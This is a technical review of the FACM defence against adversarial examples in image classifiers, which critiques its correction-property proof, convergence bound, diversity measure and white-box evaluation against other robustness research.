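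The weights therefore matter a great deal, and φᵢ learns them from clean images. A trained network usually labels nearly all of its own training images correctly, so φᵢ can reach a low loss by copying the main classifier's output and almost ignoring the head. The training data contain no attacks that fool only the main classifier or only the head. Such copying may partly explain why, as Yang and colleagues report, the modules do not reduce accuracy on clean images, but it would also limit how many of the main classifier's errors they can correct.

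The heads themselves are also weaker than they could be, because FACM freezes the network and trains only the heads. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, had earlier compared this approach with training the network and heads together from scratch. They attached six one-layer heads to each of several networks to study and remedy what they call overthinking, in which an early layer is already enough for the right answer and the remaining layers waste computation or even make the answer wrong. One remedy accepts the prediction of the first head that is confident enough. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, the same type of network as FACM's, which had an accuracy of 94.1% when run in full. When they limited average computation to a quarter of the full network's, so that early heads had to supply most of the labels, accuracy was 67.0% with the frozen network and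 85.2% with joint training. Ordinary training improves only the final output, so an early layer may help produce that output and still be a poor basis for a one-layer classifier.

### The correction property and its proof

When an adversarial example misleads a classifier, the classifier's hidden layers may still retain features of the original class. Yang and colleagues call this the correction property, and FACM depends on it. They offer a proof that adversarial examples affect the hidden layers less than the last layer.

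The proof starts by listing the labels that the heads give to an input. The classification sequence of x up to layer i is

Sᵢ = (label from head 1, label from head 2, …, label from head i)

and the final classifier supplies the last entry, number n. For each sequence, V(Sᵢ) is the region of input space in which the first i classifiers give exactly those labels. Adding another label to the sequence adds another condition, which can only shrink the region or leave it unchanged. So whenever Sᵢ₊₁ starts with Sᵢ,

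V(Sᵢ₊₁) ⊂ V(Sᵢ)

The regions are nested, and the longest sequence defines the innermost one. A clean image of a cat that the main classifier and all the heads label correctly lies in the innermost region. An adversarial example made from it gets a wrong final label, so it lies outside that region. But it may still lie inside a larger region, in which case the heads that define that region still label it "cat".

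An attack might move an image of a cat along a line, starting from 0. If the first head predicts "cat" up to 5, the second head up to 3 and the main classifier up to 2, the three regions are nested. If the attack stops at 2.1, just past the main classifier's boundary, both heads are still right. At 4, only the first head is right, and at 6 all three classifiers are wrong.

Now suppose the two heads predict "cat" only up to 1 and 1.5, while the main classifier still predicts it up to 2. The regions are still nested in the sense the proof requires, but at 2.1 both heads are wrong, so neither can correct the output. Since the nesting holds in both cases, whether a head can help depends only on where the boundaries are. The proof shows that a hidden layer may keep the right class, but not how often, if ever, this happens on adversarial examples.

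The nesting also holds for any list of classifiers in any order, regardless of their depth. If the main classifier comes first and a head second, the region where both predict "cat" lies inside the region where the main classifier does. By the same reasoning, an attack that fools the head may leave the main classifier's prediction unchanged, so the geometry doesn't make the last layer more fragile than the others.

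An assumption about the attacker does make it more fragile. Yang and colleagues argue that the perturbation misleads only the main classifier, because it is small and keeps the image as close as possible to the original. That is a fair description of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, but not of PGD, which doesn't stop at the decision boundary. Yang and colleagues also assume that the attacker wants to change only the final output.

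An attacker who also wants to fool a head may not need a larger perturbation limit. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each pixel value can change by up to 8/255 regardless of how much the others change. If the main classifier relied on the left half of the image and the head on the right half, the attacker could attack both at full strength. The head makes the attack harder only where a pixel change that helps fool one classifier makes the other harder to fool, and nothing in FACM's training encourages such conflicts.

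### How often a hidden layer keeps the right class

The proof doesn't establish the frequency, so it has to be measured in experiments. Even without an attack, hidden layers can be right when the output is wrong. In one test by Kaya and colleagues, the VGG-16 network mislabelled 41% of the test images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For about two-fifths of those errors, at least one of the six heads predicted the right class. The share reached about 50% across the networks and datasets they tested.

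This measure is generous because it counts an error as recoverable if any of six guesses is right, whereas a real system would have to identify the right one. The correct heads also gave the right class a probability of only about 0.3 on average for these images, compared with about 0.6 for other correct predictions. In a sum like the one in the table above, a head that gives "cat" 0.3 would rarely outweigh a confident "truck" from the main classifier.

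A much clearer case involved deliberate tampering. Kaya and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor, a weakness that a malicious trainer builds into the weights. The network labelled 92% of clean images correctly, but when a small white square appeared in the corner it nearly always answered "dog". Its accuracy on images with the square was 12%. The heads showed where in the network the error arose:

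| Classifier | Accuracy on images with the square |
|---|---|
| Fourth head | 87% |
| Fifth head | 76% |
| Sixth head | 38% |
| Final output | 12% |

Here the hidden layers almost always kept the right class until late in the network. Accepting the prediction of the first head that was at least 80% confident restored accuracy to 84%. But a fixed white square is an easy test for the heads, because whoever built the backdoor was trying to control only the final label, and nobody had searched for a pattern that would also fool the heads.

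Adversarial examples at the full perturbation budget are a harder test. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, measured how accurately the middle layers of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks can be used to classify them. They computed a centre for each class at each layer, without training heads, by averaging the activations of that class's training images and scaling the average to length one. A test image gets the label of the centre closest in direction to its own activations.

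This rule is very similar to FACM's heads. Comparing an image's activations with ten class centres amounts to computing ten weighted sums, with the centres as the weights, so the rule is a one-layer classifier without offsets. It gets its weights by averaging, whereas FACM learns its weights by minimising a loss.

Sun and colleagues first add up an image's similarity to each class over several layers. If even the best class scores below a threshold, they treat the image as adversarial and take a vote among layers 2, 3 and 4. Otherwise the main classifier's label stands. They attacked the networks with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, using 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. These are their results for an ordinary ResNet-18, with an adversarially trained one for comparison:

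| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Main classifier | 92.24% | 4.9% |
| Detection, then a vote of three middle layers | 80.01% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training | 78.48% | 50.74% |

The middle layers hold a lot of information that the output has lost. Much of it remains even when an attack uses its full budget, so the correction property doesn't depend on the attacker stopping at the decision boundary. The right class doesn't always survive, though, and the vote was still wrong on more than half of the attacked images. The system also lost 12 percentage points of clean accuracy, because detection sends some clean images to the weaker middle layers.

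The 46.1% is probably somewhat high, because Sun and colleagues chose the middle layers by their accuracy on adversarial examples, which a defender can't measure for an unknown attack. A vote of layers 2 and 3 alone scored 37.94%. More importantly, AutoPGD attacked only the main classifier's output, so the result holds for a grey-box attacker who ignores the middle layers. It isn't directly comparable with results for adversarial training, because an attacker has full knowledge of an adversarially trained network, whereas the attack here didn't target the vote.

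### When the attack aims at a hidden layer

In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu attack a hidden layer directly by training their own classifier on it and then running PGD to raise that classifier's loss, ignoring the network's real output. The method also works on networks without auxiliary classifiers, because anyone who can read the activations can train one.

An attack on the 17th convolutional layer of an ordinary WideResNet disrupted activations across the network and made the final label wrong. Yu and colleagues then tried the method on seven published defences, including Feature Scatter, which had looked robust in most of Gomes's tests. Perturbations aimed at an early block often made the final output wrong as well, and networks trained to withstand ordinary PGD could fail badly.

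This fits poorly with the picture of nested regions, in which an attack reaches the final classifier's boundary first and the heads' boundaries later, if at all. When the attacker starts from a hidden layer, the effect can carry forward to the output without extra effort. The attacker doesn't always have to trade off fooling the head against fooling the main classifier, because fooling the head may do most of what is needed to fool both.

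Adversarial training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, found that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks were highly vulnerable to small perturbations, even though the networks withstood attacks on the image. This is weaker evidence against FACM's heads, since an attacker who can change only the pixels can't set the activations freely. But robustness at the output doesn't guarantee robustness in the hidden layers that the heads take as input.

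### Conditioning the autoencoder on the heads

The other kind of module in FACM is a conditional version of MPD. Yang and colleagues introduce it for adversarial examples that every head misclassifies, because no combination of heads with the main classifier is likely to help with those. As in MPD, an autoencoder turns the image into a new one, which the main classifier then labels.

The difference is that the autoencoder also receives the class predictions of the first i heads, joined into one list:

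ξᵢ(x) = f₁(l₁(x)) ⊕ f₂(l₂(x)) ⊕ … ⊕ fᵢ(lᵢ(x))

Both halves of the autoencoder get this list. With an encoder Φ and a decoder Ψ, the new image is

gᵢ(x) = Ψ(Φ(x | ξᵢ(x)) | ξᵢ(x))

where the vertical bar means "given". The side information is therefore a summary of the hidden layers, much smaller than the activations themselves. Two heads on CIFAR-10 supply 20 numbers, whatever the size of the layers they read.

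The loss is the same as MPD's, with gᵢ as the autoencoder and D again the KL divergence:

min over gᵢ of E[ D(f(x) ‖ f(gᵢ(x))) ]

If i = 0, the list has no heads and g₀(x) = Ψ(Φ(x)), which is MPD without its optional temperature scaling and hidden-layer term. MPD is therefore a natural baseline for the conditional autoencoder, since any difference in accuracy should come from the condition. FACM uses several of these autoencoders, each with a different number of heads in its condition. They share all weights except those of the fully connected layers that take in the condition.

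The condition might help if, for example, the main classifier labels an attacked picture of a cat "truck" while the first two heads give "cat" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8. On clean training images, when the heads give "cat" a high probability, the main classifier nearly always does too. The autoencoder can learn this connection and, when the heads' probabilities for "cat" are high, produce an image that the main classifier labels "cat". Plain MPD would have only the altered pixels as input.

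The condition adds no information beyond what is in the image, because the heads compute it from the same altered pixels. A large enough plain autoencoder could learn the same computation. The best argument for the design is practical, since FACM's autoencoders are small, with three convolutional layers in each half, and the heads give them access to features that a much larger network has already learned.

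It also creates a shortcut. Because the heads and the main classifier usually agree on clean images, an autoencoder could reach a fairly low loss by generating a typical "cat" whenever the heads predict "cat", largely ignoring the image. The module would then mostly repeat the heads' predictions, including the wrong ones. The loss doesn't prevent this, though FACM's autoencoders may not actually behave this way.

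Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditional autoencoder performs poorly when its conditions are wrong. This is a serious limitation because they introduced the module for cases in which all the heads fail, where every condition it receives points to a wrong class. Plain MPD, which ignores the heads, might well be the better choice in those cases. The conditional version is more likely to help when some heads are right but the main classifier's error is too confident for an FA module to overturn.

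### Does the condition speed up training?

Yang and colleagues also claim that conditioning helps the autoencoder converge, meaning that training reaches a low loss in fewer steps. With m classes and n classifiers, counting the main one, there are mⁿ possible classification sequences. They reason that a plain autoencoder has to find the right sequence among all of these for each image, while a conditional autoencoder is given the first i labels and has only mⁿ⁻ⁱ possibilities left. With ten classes, three heads and the main classifier, conditioning on the three heads' labels would cut 10,000 possibilities to ten.

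But the autoencoder's loss compares only the main classifier's output for the two images and doesn't depend on the heads' labels for the new image. If the main classifier's probabilities match, the loss is low even when the heads label the new image "frog", "ship" and "dog". So the plain autoencoder never had to choose among 10,000 sequences. Giving an autoencoder the heads' labels for the original image also doesn't guarantee that the new image will get the same ones.

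The next step of the argument turns the counts into growth functions. A growth function gives the largest number of different ways in which a family of models can label M examples. It is a tool for studying generalisation, which is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. A standard result, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound, limits the probability that this difference exceeds a chosen gap γ:

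probability ≤ 4 · Π(2M) · exp(−Mγ²/8)

Π is the growth function. A smaller growth function gives a better guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new images. The number of training steps depends on the shape of the loss and the optimisation method, neither of which appears in the formula. A family with a small growth function can therefore take longer to fit its training data than a huge network.

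Yang and colleagues also appear to have swapped the base and exponent in their bound on the growth function for the plain autoencoder. They give M raised to the power mⁿ, but if each of M examples can receive any of mⁿ sequences, the number of possible labellings is mⁿ raised to the power M. With M = 1, their formula gives 1, although that example could receive any of the mⁿ sequences.

Even if we accept the formula, the resulting bound can't show that the plain autoencoder is worse. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With three heads and a gap of 0.1, the growth function in the bound is 100,000 to the power 10,000, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. The exponential factor is about 7 × 10⁻²⁸, which hardly reduces it. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a bound this large holds however well the autoencoder generalises.

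The same formula makes conditioning look very powerful. With all three heads as conditions, the growth function falls to 10⁵⁰. That is still too large for a gap of 0.1, but for a gap of 0.2 the bound drops far below 1 and gives a guarantee. With the base and exponent in the right order, the growth function could be as large as 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ with the conditions and 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ without them, so both bounds are far above 1 for every possible gap and guarantee nothing.

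The claim could still be true, since heads that already separate the classes may well give a small autoencoder a useful start. Training both versions from the same starting weights and comparing their losses at each step would test this, but it would measure only training speed. An autoencoder that quickly learns to repeat the heads' predictions would do well on this test and still fail whenever an attack fooled the heads.

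### Testing the modules separately

Yang and colleagues tested the modules one at a time under FGSM with a range of perturbation budgets, using MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (images similar to those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes). The attacker computed the perturbation from the main classifier alone in the grey-box tests, and from the main classifier, the FA modules and the conditional autoencoders together in the white-box tests.

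The two kinds of module have different baselines. The table compares the accuracy of FA modules with that of the main classifier under the same attack, and the accuracy of conditional autoencoders with that of plain MPD:

| Module and attacker | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA modules, grey-box | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| FA modules, white-box | Higher | Equal or lower | Equal or lower |
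| Conditional autoencoders, grey-box | Higher with early heads | Similar with early heads | Higher with early heads |
| Conditional autoencoders, white-box | Higher | Mostly similar | Higher |

In the grey-box tests, every FA module beat the main classifier on all three datasets at every budget. Sun and colleagues later found consistent results for their middle layers. When an attacker targets only the output, the hidden layers keep evidence of the right class, and a one-layer head can recover some of it.

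The autoencoders' grey-box results also fit this explanation. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, the condition helped when it came only from early heads. Later heads take their input from layers closer to the attacked output, so they are more likely to be wrong, and the autoencoder performs badly when the condition is wrong. Early heads are less accurate on clean images, but under this attack their distance from the output seems to have mattered more.

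In the white-box tests, where the attacker took the added heads into account, the FA modules still beat the main classifier on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they were no better than the main classifier at any budget and sometimes worse, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the modules' correction is effective only on MNIST in this setting. This contradicts the general form of their proposition that adversarial examples affect the hidden layers less than the last one. The proposition holds for attacks on the output but can fail for attacks on the whole system.

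MNIST is probably an exception because its digits are bright strokes on a plain background. Even an early layer can separate them well, which leaves the heads more room for error. Defences that work on MNIST often fail on colour photographs, and this seems true of FACM's heads too.

FGSM is also a weak attack. It takes a single step, and in the white-box tests that step had to work against many modules at once, so it was not optimal against any one of them. A stronger attack would only make the heads perform worse, which makes the failure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 more convincing and the successes less so.

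It is harder to explain why the conditional autoencoders did better than plain MPD in the white-box test on CIFAR-100, since they received predictions from the same heads that had not helped the FA modules there. Perhaps the heads still carried some information about the right class that the FA modules' last layer, trained on clean images, did not use. Or the condition may have made the gradient less useful to a one-step attack, which would be gradient masking. Running PGD with many steps against one conditional autoencoder at a time, and against plain MPD in the same way, would help to distinguish these explanations. Doing better than MPD in a white-box test is also only weak evidence of robustness, since Vacanti and Van Looveren's own attacks had reduced MPD's accuracy to almost zero.

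## FACM: combining the correction modules, and how the whole was tested

With heads on n − 1 hidden layers, FACM produces 2n predictions for every image: one from the main classifier, n − 1 from the feature analysis (FA) modules, and n from the autoencoders, including plain MPD. These predictions often disagree on an attacked image, so Yang and colleagues add a decision module, a small network that estimates which predictions are right. FACM then picks a few modules at random, favouring those with high estimates, and averages their outputs.

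### How the decision module chooses

The decision module's input is a list of all the heads' class probabilities. On an ordinary picture of a cat, most heads give "cat" the highest probability. If the early heads do so but the late ones give "truck" the highest probability, an attack is a likely cause, and the modules that rely on the early heads are probably the better choice. A three-layer network turns the list into 2n scores between 0 and 1, one for each module, counting the main classifier as one.

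The training target for each image is a list of 2n entries, one per module, each 1 if the module labels the image correctly and 0 otherwise. With a single head, the four modules are the main classifier, the FA module, plain MPD and the conditional autoencoder, in that order. If the main classifier and plain MPD mislabel an attacked image of a cat but the other two label it correctly, the target is (0, 1, 0, 1).

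Clean images alone would give the decision module almost nothing but ones, so Yang and colleagues add PGD examples with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, which they compute by raising the summed loss of all the other modules. When FACM is used on an ordinary classifier, the decision module is the only part that trains on attacked images. They generate these images once, before the decision module starts to learn, so its training does not cover attacks aimed at the decision module itself.

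Some modules are right much more often than others, so the ones in the targets are unevenly spread. To deal with this, Yang and colleagues use a focal loss:

L = −Σᵢ Yᵢ · (1 − sᵢ)² · log sᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the target for module i and sᵢ is its score. The squared factor shrinks the loss most where the score is already good. It cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.001 for a correct module with a score of 0.9, but only from 0.69 to 0.17 for one with a score of 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on the modules the network still scores too low.

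However, the printed formula doesn't penalise high scores for wrong modules, because the whole term is zero where Yᵢ is 0. A decision module that gave every module a score of 1 on every image would have a loss of zero without having learned which modules to trust. A focal loss for yes-or-no targets normally has a second term, −(1 − Yᵢ) · sᵢ² · log(1 − sᵢ), which penalises such scores. The code may include it. If it doesn't, training pushes FACM towards picking modules with equal probability.

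To turn the scores into probabilities, FACM divides each by their sum:

ωᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ

FACM draws τ of its four modules with probabilities proportional to their scores, then averages their outputs. Scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 give probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.30. Yang and colleagues use τ = 3 on the ordinary CIFAR classifiers and τ = 1 on the MNIST one.

If the second and fourth modules are right about the attacked cat and τ is 1, FACM answers correctly 75% of the time. Always using the highest-scoring module would give the right answer every time in this example. The random draw also makes it easy for an attacker to get a wrong answer by submitting the same image repeatedly, since the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

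Yang and colleagues deliberately choose the module at random. They argue that an attacker can't estimate useful gradients when the module keeps changing, as long as the modules behave differently from one another.

### What the diversity measure counts

To show that the modules do behave differently, they compare which test images each pair gets right:

ζ = (number that at least one gets right − number that both get right) / number that at least one gets right

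If module A is right on images 1 to 6 and module B on images 4 to 8, at least one is right on eight images and both are right on three, so ζ = (8 − 3)/8 = 0.625. The measure is 0 when the modules are right on exactly the same images and 1 when they are never right on the same image.

Yang and colleagues plot ζ for FGSM attacks of increasing size and find that it rises with the budget. They call this the diversity property and treat it as a reason why the combined system should resist attacks. But images that both modules get wrong don't enter the formula at all, so ζ can rise simply because fewer answers are right. Here is an invented case with 100 images:

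| | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both modules right | 85 | 5 |
| Only A right | 5 | 5 |
| Only B right | 5 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 85 |
| ζ | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Share of A's errors that B gets right | 50% | 6% |

Under each attack, one module is right and the other wrong on ten images. But ζ is six times as high under the strong attack, even though B is then nearly useless for correcting A's mistakes.

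ζ also rises as accuracy falls if the two modules make their errors independently. If each has accuracy a, ζ is 2(1 − a)/(2 − a), which is 0.18 at 90% accuracy, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 10%. We would therefore expect ζ to rise for almost any pair of classifiers that are losing accuracy. To show more than this, Yang and colleagues would have to compare ζ with its value for independent errors at the same accuracy, or report the share in the table's last row.

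Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On a classifier trained with TRADES, ζ rose only slightly as the attack grew stronger, which they attribute to the large number of images that both modules still classified correctly.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main classifier in these tests is a WideResNet-16-4, a fairly small network. Yang and colleagues tested it with ordinary training and with TRADES. For the TRADES version they dropped the autoencoders, because the heads alone did better against FGSM and PGD, and trained the heads so that their outputs change little under attack. They call this reduced system fast-FACM. These are the white-box results:

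| Attack | Budget | Ordinary | With FACM | TRADES | With fast-FACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.41% | 91.91% | 80.98% | 79.42% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 9.69% | 26.14% | 55.8% | 55.09% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 0% | 0.61% | 51.83% | 51.63% |
| AutoAttack | 8/255 | – | – | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| DeepFool | No fixed limit | 3.96% | 13.41% | 0.59% | 33.66% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | No fixed limit | 9.59% | 18.62% | 25.2% | 27.96% |
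| Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 0% | 23.76% | 48.54% | 61.78% |
| Square | 12.75/255 | 0% | 70.3% | 34.4% | 72.6% |
| NATTACK | 8/255 | 1.5% | 80% | 69% | 76% |
| Average of the last five | | 3.01% | 41.22% | 35.55% | 54.4% |

Yang and colleagues base their main claim on the average in the last row, which leaves out FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. That average rises by 38 percentage points on the ordinary classifier, and nearly four-fifths of the rise comes from the two query-only attacks, Square and NATTACK.

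Averaging over attacks is the wrong way to summarize robustness, because an image that has an adversarial example within 8/255 isn't robust at that budget, whichever attack finds it. PGD left 61 of the 10,000 test images correctly classified, so FACM's robust accuracy on the ordinary classifier is at most 0.61%. Accuracy was 80% under NATTACK, which had the same budget, only because NATTACK missed adversarial examples that PGD found. On the TRADES classifier, robust accuracy is at most the 47.1% measured under AutoAttack, which is 0.1 percentage points below the score without the heads.

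Results for DeepFool and the ℓ2 version of Carlini-Wagner must be interpreted differently, because these attacks have no fixed perturbation budget. An attack that can change an image without limit should eventually fool any classifier, so TRADES's 0.59% accuracy doesn't show that it is weak. The relevant measure is how large the perturbation had to be, which the table doesn't give. Carlini-Wagner ran for only ten steps on CIFAR-10, which may be why even the undefended classifier kept 9.59% accuracy. In Vacanti and Van Looveren's tests, the same type of attack reduced their undefended ResNet-56's accuracy to zero.

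In the grey-box tests on the ordinary classifier, FACM reached 77.61% under DeepFool and 51.06% under the ℓ∞ version of Carlini-Wagner. Two tables in the paper give different grey-box scores for PGD because they use different attack budgets. FACM scored 11.32% at a budget of 8/255 and 25.62% at 2/255.

The table with the higher score seems to compare FACM at 2/255 with other randomised defences at 8/255, which would make the comparison uneven. It puts the undefended classifier at 9.54% under FGSM, close to the 9.69% in the 8/255 tests. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues measured 24.86% for that classifier at 2/255.

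The results on the other datasets mostly show the same split. On CIFAR-100, FACM's accuracy under white-box PGD was 0.32% in the earlier version and 9.78% in the revised one, so that figure is uncertain. MNIST was an exception to the pattern, with fast-FACM raising the TRADES classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.7% to 52.9%. Some of this gain may come from the Square part of AutoAttack. Under Square alone, accuracy was 19.7% for the plain TRADES classifier and 93.4% with the heads and the random draw added. Accuracy under PGD also rose, from 70.69% to 81.93%, so Square can't explain all of the improvement.

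### Random choice without hidden layers

A query-only attack such as Square uses the scores to decide which changes to keep. When a different module may produce the output each time, the scores vary even if the image stays the same. The attack then keeps changes that did nothing and discards some that worked. It may also stop as soon as it gets a wrong label, even though drawing a module again for the same image would give the right one.

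None of this requires hidden-layer activations. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, tested a system that picks one of three ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks at random for each query. They also tried placing a "front end" before each network, a small denoiser that they had trained so briefly that its output was nearly the same as its input. Here are their results on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

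| System | Clean | PGD | Square | PGD that skips the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| Random choice of three | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| One network with a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The second row closely resembles FACM's results on the ordinary classifier, with PGD accuracy near zero and Square accuracy above 70%. These three networks have no defence apart from the random choice between them. The Square attack on FACM used a larger budget, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but it is still hard to attribute FACM's Square score to anything its heads recover.

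Yang and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared FACM with other randomised defences. One of these resizes the image by a random amount and pads it to a fixed size before classification. It needs no training and does not use hidden layers. In grey-box tests it averaged 67.23% over the five chosen attacks, compared with 62.74% for FACM, and it reached 91.27% under DeepFool. FACM did better under PGD even at equal budgets, with 11.32% against 0.87%, which suggests that its modules recover something when an attack does not account for them.

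The effect of τ also suggests that FACM's gains under the boundary-stopping and query-only attacks come from randomness. A larger τ averages more modules, which should increase any gains from combining information across layers but also makes the output less random. On the TRADES classifier for CIFAR-10, a larger τ raised accuracy on clean images and under PGD-type attacks, but lowered it under the boundary-stopping and query-only attacks.

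Yang and colleagues also ran Square with a larger budget. When the budget rose from 8/255 to 12.75/255, the accuracy of the TRADES classifier with fast-FACM fell from 76.2% to 72.6%, while six adversarially trained networks lost between 15 and 23 points. They count the small drop as a strength of their method, but when raising the budget by more than half does almost no extra harm, that is one of the usual warning signs that an attack isn't working.

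### Correcting a label by attacking it again

DeepFool is a gradient attack, so noisy scores only partly explain FACM's results against it. In the grey-box test, DeepFool stops just past the main classifier's decision boundary. The FA modules and autoencoders have slightly different boundaries, and the perturbed input is still on the correct side of many of them. In the white-box test, DeepFool stops just past the boundary of all the modules combined, and three randomly drawn modules may again disagree with that combination.

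Images this close to a boundary are easy to repair by other means. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) does this by attacking the image a second time. The method assumes that the input is adversarial, so the classifier's current label k is wrong. It uses the classifier's gradients to lower the confidence in k until the label changes, and takes the new label as the corrected one. A PGD-type attack would do this with its usual steps, but would compute the loss for k instead of the true class and leave out the projection. The method needs no training and no limit on the number of steps.

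If DeepFool leaves the scores at 3.01 for "truck", 3.00 for "cat" and 1.00 for "dog", a tiny step away from "truck" restores "cat". If PGD raises "truck" to 15 while "cat" and "dog" are both near 5, the second attack must move the image much further and could easily arrive at "dog". Morimoto and colleagues expect trouble in similar cases, such as query-only attacks that end far from the boundary and targeted attacks that push the image into a class to which the classifier had assigned a low probability. They still report consistent results across up to seven attack methods, on images and speech.

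The method depends on a separate detector, because on a clean image the second attack would replace a correct label with a wrong one. Some detectors exploit the same weakness by counting the steps needed to change the label, since an adversarial example near the boundary needs fewer than a clean image. An attacker who knows about either procedure can push the image further into the wrong class.

A good DeepFool score for FACM is therefore weak evidence about hidden layers, since Morimoto and colleagues recover the original class from the classifier's output and input gradient alone. Sun and colleagues' 46.1% under a full-budget attack is better evidence for FACM's correction property, but the attacker there also ignored the middle layers.

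### Attacking a random draw

Whether the white-box attacks were strong enough depends on how they handled FACM's randomness. The standard tool is Expectation over Transformation (EoT), which averages gradients over many random runs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that EoT breaks some earlier randomised defences, but they do not describe using it against FACM. Their white-box attacks instead target an ensemble of all the modules.

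With equal weights, this is close to what EoT would compute, because the average over many draws is a weighted sum of all the modules. It still ignores the decision module, which changes the weights for each image. An attacker who included the decision module could search for perturbations that shift probability towards modules that are already wrong. In the four-module example, lowering the combined probability of the two correct modules from 0.75 to 0.2 would usually produce the wrong answer without making either of them misclassify the image.

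In the earlier version of their paper, Yang and colleagues say that the attacked ensemble differs from the modules that make the prediction. They describe the result as "not the real white-box attack, but almost the black-box transfer attack", and offer this as a reason why FACM works. It is at least as good a reason to distrust the white-box scores, because someone designing an attack who knew about the mismatch could target those modules instead.

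At a budget of 2/255, measured accuracy under PGD was 32.86% in the white-box test and only 25.93% in the grey-box test. Under FGSM, it was 60.26% and 49.61%, respectively. A white-box attacker could have used the grey-box perturbations, so the true white-box accuracy under attack at this budget can't be above 25.93%.

PGD at 8/255 needed no refinement, and work on other randomised defences suggests that this is common. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) took five defences that earlier researchers had broken with EoT and attacked them without it. They used smaller steps or more of them, and the attacks still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Random resizing and padding, which did so well in Yang and colleagues' comparison, failed on every image after 200 gradient computations, whereas the original EoT attack had used 30,000.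 Each PGD step uses a new random draw, so a long run of small steps averages over the randomness even without EoT.

Gao and colleagues also use a small model to show why averaging removes the protection. Each input is a single number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier predicts the class from the number's sign. It is right on 84.1% of inputs, or 69.1% if an attacker may shift each number by 0.5. If the defence adds fresh random noise, also with a standard deviation of 1, before classifying, accuracy falls to 76.0% on clean inputs and 63.8% on attacked ones. A majority vote over many noisy runs restores the clean accuracy because it gives the same answers as the original classifier, so its accuracy under attack is also the same 69.1%.

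Gao and colleagues measure robustness only on inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack. By this measure, noise raises the score slightly, from 82.2% to 83.9%, even though fewer inputs in total are still classified correctly after the attack. Averaged over many draws, FACM is a fixed classifier, though it differs from the original because it contains other modules. This averaged classifier has to withstand attack without help from the randomness, and the PGD results suggest that on CIFAR-10 it doesn't.

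Averaging can also weaken an attack. Suppose FACM chooses between two modules with equal probability, and raising a pixel's value fools one of them while lowering it fools the other. The two gradients cancel, so an attack on the average doesn't change the pixel and accuracy stays at 100%. Raising the pixel's value would have fooled one module and cut expected accuracy to 50%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack for random ensembles, called ARC, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022). The basic version, for linear classifiers with two classes, goes through the members one at a time. For each member it finds g, the direction that fools that member with the smallest change, and proposes a new perturbation:

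δ̂ = γ(δ + βg)

Here δ is the perturbation so far. ARC makes β large enough to fool the current member whenever that member's boundary lies within the budget, and γ rescales the result to use the full budget. ARC keeps the proposal only if the ensemble's average accuracy doesn't go up. In the two-module example, ARC would change the pixel at its first step. Attacking FACM this way, with the decision module's weights in the average, would be a fairer white-box test than attacking the plain ensemble.

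AutoAttack doesn't guarantee a reliable score for a randomized system either. Boytsov and colleagues built the three-network system from classifiers that had some adversarial training (at 2/255), with front ends added. It scored 90.8% against a combination of AutoAttack's EoT version and Square at 8/255. Perturbations computed on the classifiers without the front ends reduced that to 18.2%. The front ends had masked the gradients, and the random choice had made Square ineffective, which would otherwise have revealed the masking.

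They also point out that the standard version of AutoAttack doesn't use EoT and gives only an easily missed warning when the system is randomised. Fast-FACM's 47.1% is therefore an upper bound that a purpose-built attack might lower. AutoAttack gave almost the same result with and without the heads, so there is little sign of masking on the scale that Boytsov and colleagues found.

An attack designed for FACM could use its heads directly. For *LAFEAT* (2021), Yu and colleagues had to train their own classifiers on the hidden layers, but FACM already includes such classifiers, and a white-box attacker can read their weights. Maximising the loss of an early head might disturb the later heads, the main classifier and the autoencoders' conditions together, because each depends on the layers after that head or on the head itself.

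Better training of the hidden layers might make this harder. Kumari and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks became more robust when also trained against perturbations of a hidden layer. Fast-FACM trains its heads against attacked images but does not change the TRADES-trained layers beneath them. Kumari and colleagues also used the hidden-layer weakness to build an attack on the image, which performed about as well as PGD on several datasets.

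### Running costs and independent tests

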